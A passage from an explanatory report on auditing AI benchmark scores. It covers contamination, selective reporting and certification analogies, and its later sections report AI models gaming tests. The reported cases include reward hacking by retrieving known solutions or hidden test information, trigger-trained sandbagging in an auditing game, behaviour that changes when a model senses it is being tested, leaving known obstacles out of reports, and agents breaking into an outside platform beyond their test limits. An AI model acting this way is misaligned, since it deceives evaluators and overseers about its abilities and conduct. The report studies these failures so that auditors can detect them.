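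6. The certification body reviews the report, sends back questions, and issues the certificate together with a public summary.

In the terms used here, the laboratory is the evaluator and the certification body audits it. In Germany the certifier has been the Federal Office for Information Security, and in the United States it is a partnership run by the National Security Agency. The certifier decides which laboratories may take part, can withdraw its approval, and issues guidance so that laboratories interpret requirements the same way. During the evaluation, its staff can question the test plan or attend the testing. At the end, they check whether the laboratory applied the methodology properly and whether its conclusions follow from its evidence. They seldom repeat the whole evaluation, so a laboratory that tested superficially but reported its work correctly may well pass their review.

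Certifiers also check one another. About thirty countries accept one another's certificates, within limits that they tightened in 2014. Certifiers from other member countries periodically visit each certification body and follow some of its cases, which is close to the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues want for AI. Since February 2025, the European Union has been replacing its members' national schemes with a common one, under which private certification bodies can issue certificates at the lower of two levels.

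All this checking does more for the integrity of the evaluation than for its validity. Windows 2000 earned a Common Criteria certificate in 2002 at the fourth of seven levels, which describe how thoroughly the laboratory examined a product, not how secure it is. The protection profile it met assumed a well-managed site whose users were not hostile. Microsoft kept releasing security patches for the system for years. Even if the laboratory and the certifier did their jobs perfectly, a buyer who connected the system to the internet would have learned little from the certificate about the attacks to expect.

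A certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration. A patched version is strictly a different product, so the vendor has to ask the certifier to extend the certificate or pay for another evaluation. In practice, many customers must choose between the certified version and the safer, patched one.

### How far this carries over to tests of AI ability

The TPC and MLPerf have an advantage over the evaluator of the 500 programming tasks because what they measure stays the same. The TPC approved TPC-C in 1992 and still listed it as an active benchmark in July 2026. MLPerf's questions can safely be public because vendors in its closed division must all use the same model without retraining it, and LoadGen checks that the system computes the answers. In a test of ability, the evaluator wants to measure the model itself, and a model that has seen the questions in training may remember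 the answers.

Speed runs are also easy to repeat. After the round known as Inference v6.0, AMD published step-by-step instructions for reproducing its own results, down to the commands. The test can be as long as its designers like, because LoadGen never runs out of questions. MLPerf's first version for running models had a scenario in which the system had to answer 99% of questions within a time limit. To find how many questions that took, the designers used the same formula that opinion pollsters use:

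*n* = *z*² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *m*²

Here *p* is the share being measured (0.99), *m* is the acceptable margin of error (they chose 0.0005, or a twentieth of a percentage point) and *z* is 2.576 for 99% confidence. The result is 262,742 questions, which they rounded up to about 270,000.

If the 500 tasks are a random sample of tasks of that kind, the same formula gives the developer's 72% a margin of about five percentage points either way at 99% confidence. Narrowing the margin to half a point would take about 53,500 tasks, and somebody would have to write each one and make sure its scoring was right. An auditor who reruns the 500 tasks and gets 70% therefore can't conclude much from the difference alone, whereas a TPC auditor would have reason to question a two-point gap.

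Speed benchmarks age too, so the contrast is one of degree. On the TPC's first benchmark, the best score rose from 33 transactions a second in 1990 to 3,692 a few years later. Shanley doubts that real systems improved 111-fold. Part of the rise came from vendors learning how best to run the test, and part came from the fact that nobody had optimised the first score. MLPerf also adds and retires tasks. *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (insideHPC, 2025) covers a round that introduced new ones.

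These bodies have a procedure for retiring outdated tests and results, which most AI benchmarks lack. When the TPC changes a test so much that old and new scores are no longer comparable, it must give the test a new major version number. Vendors can normally submit results on the old version for another 60 days, and six months after that the TPC marks the remaining old scores as historical. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that reports on AI audits include "obsolescence criteria". AI benchmarks could fairly easily adopt something similar, for instance by retiring a set of tasks once they turn up in training data.

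Auditing is harder when the model changes. In a TPC-C result, the vendor may later replace a cable or disk that is no longer sold, but never the server or the database software. AI developers often update a model under the same product name, and they may retire it within a year or two. The TPC's updated audit, which looks mainly at what has changed, suggests one way to limit the cost. But it requires knowing which parts a change leaves unaffected, and nobody can know that with much confidence after a model has been trained further. The auditor would probably have to rerun at least a sample of the tasks on every new version, and the developer would have to keep the old version available for comparison.

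## How can a developer inflate a test result, and how would an auditor find out?

A developer can raise a model's reported score without improving the model, usually without falsifying any numbers. It might train the model on the test questions, test many versions and publish the one that scored highest by chance, or leave out the runs that went badly. These methods leave different traces, so an auditor has to check for each of them. Several also happen by accident, so finding one does not prove that the developer meant to inflate the score.

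### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a test's questions or answers get into a model's training data. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks on which AI companies widely quoted their scores when they launched new models. Each task gives the model the code of an open-source Python project and a description of a fault, and the model writes a fix. The model passes only if its fix passes every hidden test. The code, the fault reports and the original human fixes are on the public internet, where AI developers collect much of their training data.

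OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers screen 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company has stopped reporting scores on it. Engineers re-examined 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). That is at least 16% of the set. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had earlier judged the set's error rate to be relatively low. The most common fault was a test that rejected correct fixes. In one task, the tests look for a function whose name the description never mentions, so a model can pass only by guessing or remembering the name.

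Faulty tasks like this lower the score of a model that hasn't seen the answers, but they can also help an auditor detect one that has. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model recalled roughly which release of Django, a popular web framework, had introduced a parameter that the task description left out. A programmer might also know this from Django's public release notes, so one such pass is weak evidence, but general knowledge is a less likely explanation for 31 of them.

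OpenAI then looked for contamination directly. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task, including the correct fix, and had it question OpenAI's own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns. A second model judged how much each answer revealed, and for the worst cases a third check made sure that GPT-5's questions had not given the answer away. All three models could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the description, for some tasks. This method can miss a lot of contamination, since a model that can't recite an answer may still have learned from it.

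It can also mislead in the other direction, because a model that has read a lot of Django code might reconstruct a fix without having seen the task. Comparing the result with similar code from outside the benchmark helps. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), which introduces a newer programming benchmark, cites work by Liang and colleagues in which models reproduced SWE-bench fixes far more often than such code.

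Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, disguised the tasks instead. They reworded the descriptions, renamed files and functions, reordered the code within each file and rewrote the lines near the fault without changing their behaviour. The pass rates of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, and renaming caused the largest drop. To check whether disguised code is simply harder to work with, the team repeated the exercise on tasks created after the models' release. Pass rates held up on those tasks, although the models took more steps, so memory is the likelier explanation for the drop. The true effect of memory may be larger, since a model could still recognise a familiar fault under its new names.

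An auditor has several other checks available, each with its own blind spot:

- Compare every passing answer with the reference answer. The makers of *SWE Atlas* (2026), another programming benchmark, looked for a cluster of near-identical answers and found none, but they acknowledge that this doesn't prove the absence of contamination. A model may remember the idea of a fix and write it in its own words, and two honest programmers may write the same one-line fix.
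- Set the same task in several separate sessions. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) rests on the idea that a memorised answer comes out the same each time. So does the answer to an easy task with one natural solution.
- Search the training data for the questions. Only someone with access to the developer's records can do this, and a plain text search misses reworded copies. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) points out that rewording can be a deliberate disguise, but can also creep in when a developer trains on another model's output or on web discussions of the test.
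- Write new tasks after training has finished and see whether the score holds. The new tasks may be easier or harder than the old ones, so a gap needs interpreting.

Statistical detectors, which try to tell from a model's confidence whether it has seen a text, are less dependable. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten detection methods on models that reason at length and found settings in which most did little better than guessing. Outsiders can therefore find strong evidence of contamination, but finding none is only weak evidence that a model is clean. An auditor who can read the training records, or who holds a sealed set of questions, can check for contamination much more reliably.

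When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks are longer and on which it had found much less contamination. The best pass rate on the new set's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic screen flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher confirmed 200 of these as broken, while human engineers, working five to a task, counted 249. OpenAI estimated that 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation in July 2026, about five months after making it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

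In October, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks, almost twice as many as OpenAI's engineers had marked, though this work also included making the scoring harder to cheat. The new protocol stops a model from looking up fixes during the test but not from using fixes it saw in training, which the paper lists as a limitation.

### Testing many versions and publishing the best

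Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good versions of a model on a leaderboard whose scores have a standard error of 10 points, which is the typical size of the luck in a score. The version with the luckiest error comes top. If the errors follow a bell curve, the largest of 27 averages about 2.0 standard errors, so the developer can expect its top-scoring version to land about 20 points above its true value.

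| Equally good versions tested | Expected gain from publishing only the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

The gain from reporting only the best of several versions rises quickly at first and then flattens, so even a few unreported versions matter. For a score of 72% on 500 tasks, the standard error is at most 2 percentage points, and the best of 27 tries could come out near 76%. The real gain from repeating the same 500 tasks would be smaller, because a model solves some tasks every time and others never.

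Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The organisation behind it, LMArena (now called Arena), turns the votes into a score for each model. It also lets developers enter unreleased models under code names and see the results privately. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. To find the private entries, they collected about 5,800 contests between January and March 2025, along with the anonymous models' answers about their own identity. They attributed 27 private versions to Meta before its Llama 4 release, and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that read images.

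Many of the researchers who wrote the paper work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the same leaderboard. They disclose this, and say the study grew out of their experience with the leaderboard. They used Cohere's access to enter the same small model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

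LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. LMArena denies favouring large companies, saying that any provider may test as many versions as capacity allows and that it published this policy in March 2024. It also notes that the scores of the two identical copies lie within each other's margins of error. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who may discard a score can keep the higher of two results that differ only by noise.

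LMArena has the stronger argument about the size of the effect. The paper's simulation depends on an assumed spread between versions, and its reported gains are inconsistent, at about 100 points for 10 versions in the summary and about 50 points for 20 in the main text. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes arrive. By the arithmetic above, that would fit a standard error of about 5 points. The margins in Cohere's experiment were roughly 20 points either way, which suggests a standard error nearer 10 and a gain nearer 22. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how many votes each version had received when the developer chose among them.

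New votes reduce the effect of luck because they weren't used to select the model. If the old votes still count, the effect shrinks gradually. A model whose score was 20 points too high by luck after 1,000 private votes is still about 10 points too high after another 1,000.

LMArena at first proposed to mark scores as provisional only if a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the tag it introduced in September 2025 covers any model that visitors first tested anonymously, and the model's score stays "preliminary" until enough new votes have come in. Under Arena's April 2026 policy, nobody can halt the test of a public model once it has begun, and Arena will publish the score whatever it is. Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish every private score permanently and to limit developers to perhaps three versions at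 a time. Arena has done neither, and a developer may still withdraw an unreleased model and keep the result private.

Readers of the leaderboard therefore don't learn how many versions a developer tried. An auditor could ask Arena for its list of entries, which is better evidence than the developer's own list. For a company's in-house tests, the closest equivalent is the computers' usage log. If the developer tried many versions, the auditor can have the winning one scored again on new data and report that score instead.

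### Entering a different version

When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, the model that had done well on the LMArena leaderboard, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was not the one the public could download. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes in a blog post and dates 8 April, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests, added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and promised to tighten its rules.

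Under Arena's April 2026 policy, a developer that wants a score for a model it is about to release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and must make the model public within two weeks of the score. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model until it can test the public version.

A written promise gives an auditor something to check. If the auditor can read the model's files, they can check it with a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if any part of the file is altered. But most commercial models run on the developer's own computers, and customers never see the files. In that case, the auditor has to buy access like any other customer, so that the developer can't supply a special version, and rerun the test.

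An auditor learns more from a rerun by comparing the results task by task. Suppose the developer reported that its model solved 360 of 500 tasks (72%), but the public version solves 335 (67%). From the percentages alone, that gap could easily be chance. But suppose the public version failed 40 tasks that the reported version solved, and solved only 15 that the reported version failed. If the two were the same model, those 55 differences should split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 40 to 15 would occur about once in a thousand times. The auditor would still need to rule out an innocent cause, such as a different time limit.

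### Undisclosed tools, prompts and extra attempts

The same model can get quite different scores depending on what the evaluator allows, such as a second attempt. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* covers the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, most of them unpublished. Tier 4 then had 48 problems. GPT-5 Pro solved six of them (13%) through OpenAI's website and six through Epoch's own testing software, but not the same six. Counting a problem as solved if either run got it right gives eight, or 17%. Epoch reported all three figures. A developer that reported only the 17%, without mentioning the two attempts, would have a score a third higher than that of an equally good rival with one attempt.

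If a model has a chance *p* of solving any given problem in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With *p* at 12.5% and two attempts, that gives 23%. The actual figure is lower, at 17%, because GPT-5 Pro solves some problems almost every time and most of them never. An auditor who suspects extra attempts therefore can't use this formula to correct the score and has to recalculate it from the first attempt on each task.

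To check for an inflated result, the auditor needs the transcripts, which should show one attempt per task, and the settings for the run, which should match the published description. That description should be detailed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, for example, gives the full wording of the instructions, the list of software available to the model, a limit of a million tokens per problem and the point at which the model must submit an answer. Arena names the coding software around a model in some of its leaderboard entries, and *ExpertCrowd-SWE* cites work by Huang and colleagues that avoids differences in software by giving every model the same single tool. Arena also lets a developer choose the standing instructions for its model, so two entries with identical model files may behave differently.

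### Privileged access to the test

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, where earlier models had scored less than 2%. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, and that its developer, Epoch, had not disclosed this until the day of the announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. After one of Epoch's contractors complained on the forum LessWrong, Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised.

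Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the questions and answers, except for 50 problems that Epoch was still preparing, for which it would get only the questions. Epoch had needed permission to name OpenAI as the funder, but could have told the mathematicians that an AI company was paying. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, as Besiroglu's reply under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* disclosed. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed OpenAI's score was accurate, but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it before testing the model on the withheld problems (quoted in The Decoder).

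An auditor can check for memorisation by comparing a model's scores on shared and withheld problems, and Epoch later made this possible for the hardest problems. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48, while Epoch withheld the questions and answers for the other 20. GPT-5 Pro solved five of the withheld problems (25%) and three of the shared ones (11%), the opposite of what memorised answers would produce. The numbers are small and don't explain how o3 earlier scored 25%, but they are evidence against simple memorisation by GPT-5 Pro.

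This comparison can't detect a developer that studies the shared problems and trains on many others of the same kind, because its scores will rise on the withheld ones too. Singh and colleagues found something similar with data from Chatbot Arena. They estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of visitors' questions. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from none to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI as the judge, so the result may not carry over to the live leaderboard. Even if it carries over only partly, the developers with the most Arena data have an advantage that an auditor could not detect by comparing test questions with training files.

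Epoch now promises to tell contributors and the public about funding and access from the start, and according to the benchmark's page, OpenAI has exclusive access to part of the set. An auditor would want such terms in writing and would ask who received the questions, when, and what they did next.

### Leaving out bad results

If a model passes 360 of 500 tasks and its run crashes on 50 others, a developer can count the crashes as failures and report 72%, or exclude them and report 80% (360 of 450). Either may be defensible, depending on whether the model or the test machinery caused the crashes. But the developer may choose after seeing both figures and report only the higher one.

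Excluding tasks from a test can be legitimate. *SWE Atlas* describes how Anthropic, when it released Claude Opus 4.7, screened three SWE-bench sets for signs of memorisation and left the suspect tasks out of its headline scores. Anthropic disclosed the exclusion, so readers can judge it for themselves, and if a model tends to pass tasks it has memorised, leaving them out lowers its score. An undisclosed exclusion under a vaguer rule could easily raise the score.

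An auditor first checks that the number of runs the machines started equals the number in the report plus the number excluded, and that each exclusion has a reason. The auditor can then check whether the records of the remaining runs are correct. One programming transcript can run to hundreds of pages, so reading every record may be too expensive, and auditors draw a random sample instead.

If a fraction *f* of the records is false, the chance that one random record is sound is 1 − *f*, and the chance that *n* random records are all sound is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The sample therefore includes at least one false record with probability

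1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

When *f* is 5%, a sample of 59 records gives a probability of 95%. When *f* is 1%, the auditor needs 299 records for the same probability. The required number is roughly 3 divided by *f* and depends very little on the total number of records, so a set of 50,000 transcripts needs hardly more reading than a set of 1,000. In the earlier example, where 20 of the 360 reported passes were really failures, a sample of 59 passes would include at least one of the 20 about 97% of the time.

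The rule assumes that the auditor recognises any false record they read. This is a strong assumption, because a transcript that looks like a success may hide a shortcut that only an expert would notice. If the auditor spots half of the false records in the sample, the effective fraction falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the sample has to grow from 59 to 119 records. The auditor must also choose the records at random and not tell the developer beforehand which ones.

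If all 59 records in a sample are sound, the auditor can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of all the records are false. But if 1% were false, a sample of that size would miss them more often than not. A sample also can't include records that the developer has deleted, so the auditor has to count the records before sampling them.

### Honest error and manipulation

An auditor can ask for a wrong figure to be corrected without establishing whether the error was deliberate. If it was an honest mistake, the auditor can fix the number and move on, but if it was deliberate, every other figure from the same team needs closer checking.

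Honest errors usually push scores in both directions. In June 2026, after an AI-assisted review, Epoch released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. These errors affected every developer's score, and there is no sign that anybody planned them. SWE-Bench Pro had some tests that were too strict, which lowered scores, and others that checked too little, which raised them. A developer's own test is more suspicious if its doubtful decisions all move the score the same way. Suppose an auditor finds ten judgement calls that could equally well have gone either way, and all ten raised the score. Chance alone would produce that result about once in 1,000 times.

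Even a run of favourable corrections doesn't prove dishonesty. Sincere people can produce one, because a team will hunt for a bug when a score is disappointing and will probably publish a good score. The date of the team's rule for crashed runs is more informative. If the team wrote the rule before the test began, it could not have chosen the rule to suit the result. If the rule first appears after the scores, the auditor should calculate the figure with and without the rule and publish both.

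Even when the facts are public, it can be unclear whether a developer broke a rule. Meta's leaderboard entry had "Experimental" in its name, and LMArena described the episode as a difference over how to interpret its policy. Under the rules of the time, an auditor could have shown that the tested and released versions differed, but would have had trouble showing that Meta broke a rule. A signed statement that the versions are identical removes most of that doubt, because a developer that signs it and then releases a different version has made a false claim.

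## What if the AI system itself games the test?

A developer that trains on no test questions, keeps every run and discloses every setting can still report a wrong score, because the model may find a way to score well without doing what the test is meant to measure. Developers train models partly by rewarding results that score well, such as code that passes its checks. This strengthens whatever behaviour raises the score, even if it isn't what the developer wants. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a model that researchers trained to spot pneumonia on chest X-rays. It learned to recognise scans from hospitals with more pneumonia patients, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

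Nobody intended that result, and the X-ray model had no plan to deceive anyone. Intent is harder to judge in current models, which can work on a task for hours, use tools, and sometimes write in their reasoning that they are looking for a way to satisfy the scorer. "Cheating" here describes what a model did, whether or not it had anything like an intention.

A model can raise its score by reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the task's designers did not intend, or lower it by sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, is most harmful in tests of behaviour, where it tends to make the model look better than it will be once people use it.

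### Reward hacking

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In some runs, the model obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer. METR's summary gives no percentage for how often the model cheated.

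Other testers do give percentages, which vary widely. Cursor, which makes AI coding software, had an AI model read 731 runs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. According to Rogero, the model judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model stays within its permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

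The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic do fairly well on a cheating benchmark from the security startup Gray Swan. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a cheating rate of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra over 25 scenarios, and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Models from Google, Nvidia, SpaceXAI and others had double-digit rates. Gray Swan wants the rate very close to zero, because a model that works all day has many chances to cheat.

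These figures measure different behaviour on different tasks, so they can't show a trend. How often a model cheats also depends on how hard the tasks are. Rogero cites a benchmark on which some models that behaved well on the standard tasks began to cheat on harder versions. Asking models not to cheat has had limited success. In a 2025 METR experiment, a model reward-hacked in 80% of runs, both under the original instructions and when METR added a request not to cheat. When METR asked it to use only methods that the designer probably intended, the rate was 95%.

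The studies Rogero collects give mixed results on whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. Results on the benchmark ImpossibleBench showed the same pattern, except for Claude models. On another benchmark, SpecBench, more capable models did less reward hacking. An auditor who wants to know how often a particular model cheats on a particular test will probably have to check that model on that test.

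### How cheating changes the measured ability

An evaluator that finds cheating runs must decide how to score them. Suppose 60 of the 360 passes in the 500-task programming example came from shortcuts. The evaluator could leave them in and report 72%, mark them as failures and report 60% (300 of 500), or discard them and report 68% (300 of 440).

None of these is quite right. Leaving the runs in gives credit for work the model did not do. Marking them as failures assumes that the model could not have solved any of those tasks honestly, which may be too harsh. Discarding them can also bias the score. If models cheat mostly when they are stuck, the discarded tasks are harder than average, and the score on the remaining 440 overstates the model's ability.

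With METR's results the choice mattered far more. METR reports a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. The estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
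| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is at least 23 times the lowest. By comparison, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing a mistake in its statistical model lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

The spread is so large because METR has few long tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. A few runs on those tasks largely determine whether a strong model's estimate is 10 hours or 100, and discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of them.

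METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing systems, based on the long-term trend in AI progress and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That judgement seems reasonable, but part of the evidence for it came from the developer. An auditor would also want to see the records behind those scores and know how OpenAI had treated cheating in them.

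If an evaluator publishes only one of the three figures, readers need to know which. An auditor can ask for all three and for the number of runs affected. If the figures differ widely, the best remedy is to close the loophole and rerun the affected tasks.

### Sandbagging

An evaluator testing for a dangerous ability, such as skill at cyberattacks, worries more about a score that is too low than one that is too high. A model might underperform on purpose because it has reasoned that a high score would have unwelcome consequences. It might also underperform by accident, if training meant to remove the ability only taught the model not to show it. A dishonest developer could train a model to fail the test, to avoid the extra safeguards that a high score would require.

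There is little evidence that current models often game tests unprompted. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR judge that strategic underperformance (sandbagging) was unlikely. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) lists underperformance on ability tests among the behaviours that Apollo has seen in models since late 2024. Forkast reported that when Apollo tested GPT-5.6 Sol for sandbagging, the model was wrong about what the test measured in about 70% of the samples in which it tried to game the test.

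The UK's AI Security Institute ran a contest to test whether evaluators would notice competent sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how a red team of three or four people prepared five models. They trained two to underperform unless a hidden trigger appeared in the prompt. With the trigger, a sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test, which proved that it had the ability. The other three models were honest and could score no more than five points below the models they came from.

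A blue team, also of three or four people, received the models and their results on tests of reasoning, science, programming, computer security and noughts and crosses. It had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests. In the first phase it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, vary the prompts and use probes, which are simple detectors for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It could compare each model with a weaker one it knew to be honest, but not with the others in the game. In the second phase it had 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table gives the blue team's estimate of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

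| Model | Truth | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team was right about one of five models in the first phase and two in the second, which is worse than random guessing would do on average. After the first phase, it wrote that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed.

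The red team had trained the sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model, so their mistakes looked honest. It had also given some models harmless oddities, such as switching languages halfway through their reasoning, which made honest transcripts look suspicious. Relying on the probes would have led the blue team to somewhat better answers, but the oddities triggered the probes too, and the team did not trust them enough.

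Training worked much better. Training on one correct example of how to answer a test's questions restored both sandbaggers to full performance on that test, but training on a different test did not help. The blue team caught Cedar this way but ran out of time before trying it on the test where Oak was holding back. Training sometimes improved honest models as well, so an improvement does not prove sandbagging.

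Taylor and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging rather than wait for a reliable way to detect it. That may be enough for a test of dangerous abilities, because the reader mainly wants to know what the model can do, and an auditor can check that the evaluator tried the training and reported the higher score.

One limit of the exercise is that the red team trained its models directly to underperform, as a malicious developer might. This probably left fewer traces than a model would leave if it reasoned its way to sandbagging, but trained-in sandbagging may also be easier to undo. Another limit is that there was only one blue team, and both sandbagging models in the final game came from the same original model. In an earlier trial with five simpler models, reading transcripts and varying prompts mostly worked, though one sandbagging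 model went undetected.

### Evaluation awareness

There is now experimental evidence that AI models, like people, behave better under inspection. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI to measure how often the model o3 took covert actions, such as withholding information it should have passed on. Some of o3's written reasoning mentioned that the situation might be a test. When the researchers removed those remarks, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

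As a rough illustration, if half the runs in an evaluation contained such reasoning, those starting rates would imply covert actions in about 19% of runs, compared with about 24% if none did. An accurate record of the test would then understate the problem by about a fifth. The effect could be smaller or larger in other models, and o3 is now an old one.

A model can also behave differently in tests without writing anything about them. Anthropic examined its Mythos Preview model using probes and a tool that turns internal activity into words. It found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned such awareness in 0.8%. With another method, Anthropic found signs in 16% of cases where the model had not mentioned a test. These figures depend on how well the tools read a model's internal activity, which is hard to check.

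Apollo concludes that evaluators who see only a model's inputs and outputs should assume that the model is always aware of being tested and that this awareness materially affects their results. That goes further than Apollo's evidence, which comes from a few models and shows an effect on some behaviours. Apollo is also an outside evaluator arguing for more access, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the assumption is a sensible precaution when the test concerns deception.

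Recent evidence on whether models recognise tests is hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that it was being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 had, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. It may have noticed tests less often, or only mentioned them less often. In November 2026 OpenAI reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra also had the lowest reward-hacking rate on Gray Swan's benchmark, at 0.8%. It may cheat less, or it may recognise the benchmark's scenarios as tests, and the rate alone can't show which.

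METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's crude misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had caught and reported it, which suggests that OpenAI would also catch something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR says it could become more worried, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A weakness of this argument is that it makes both good and bad results consistent with danger. An auditor can still treat a sudden improvement as a reason to examine how the developer achieved it. A developer that repaired its training tasks so that cheating was no longer rewarded has a better explanation than one that penalised the model whenever its reasoning mentioned cheating.

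### What an auditor checks

The auditor should start by reading transcripts, and the sampling rule for false records still applies. But which transcripts to read depends on the problem. Reward hacking is found among the passes, so the auditor should read more of the passes on the hardest tasks. To find sandbagging, the auditor has to read failures and judge whether the model was capable of avoiding the mistake. The blue team's experience suggests that this is much harder.

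A transcript may also be incomplete or misleading, particularly the model's own account of what it did. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. The auditor can compare the transcript with records from systems outside the model's control, such as the test computer's command log, the network traffic and the scorer's files. If the transcript describes two hours of work on a program but the computer's log shows that the finished program arrived in one step, the auditor has reason to investigate. The comparison is less reliable if the model can get into those systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation, well outside the limits of their test.

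Auditors also need to know whether a task can be solved as intended, because a scorer that rejects correct answers, as with the faulty SWE-bench tasks, favours a model that remembers or cheats over an honest one. They can ask a competent person to solve a sample of tasks under the model's conditions, or check that the reference answer passes. Impossible tasks can be useful when included deliberately. ImpossibleBench uses tests that contradict the instructions, so any pass shows that the model took a shortcut.

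Rerunning the test under changed conditions can separate explanations that one run leaves open. The auditor might change one of these things at a time:

- Close a suspected loophole. If the score falls sharply on the affected tasks and nowhere else, the earlier passes probably depended on it.
- Make the situation look more like ordinary use. A change in behaviour is evidence of evaluation awareness, although the new scenario may differ in other ways too.
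- Give the model a correct example or a little training on the task. A large improvement means that the first score was too low, whatever the reason.

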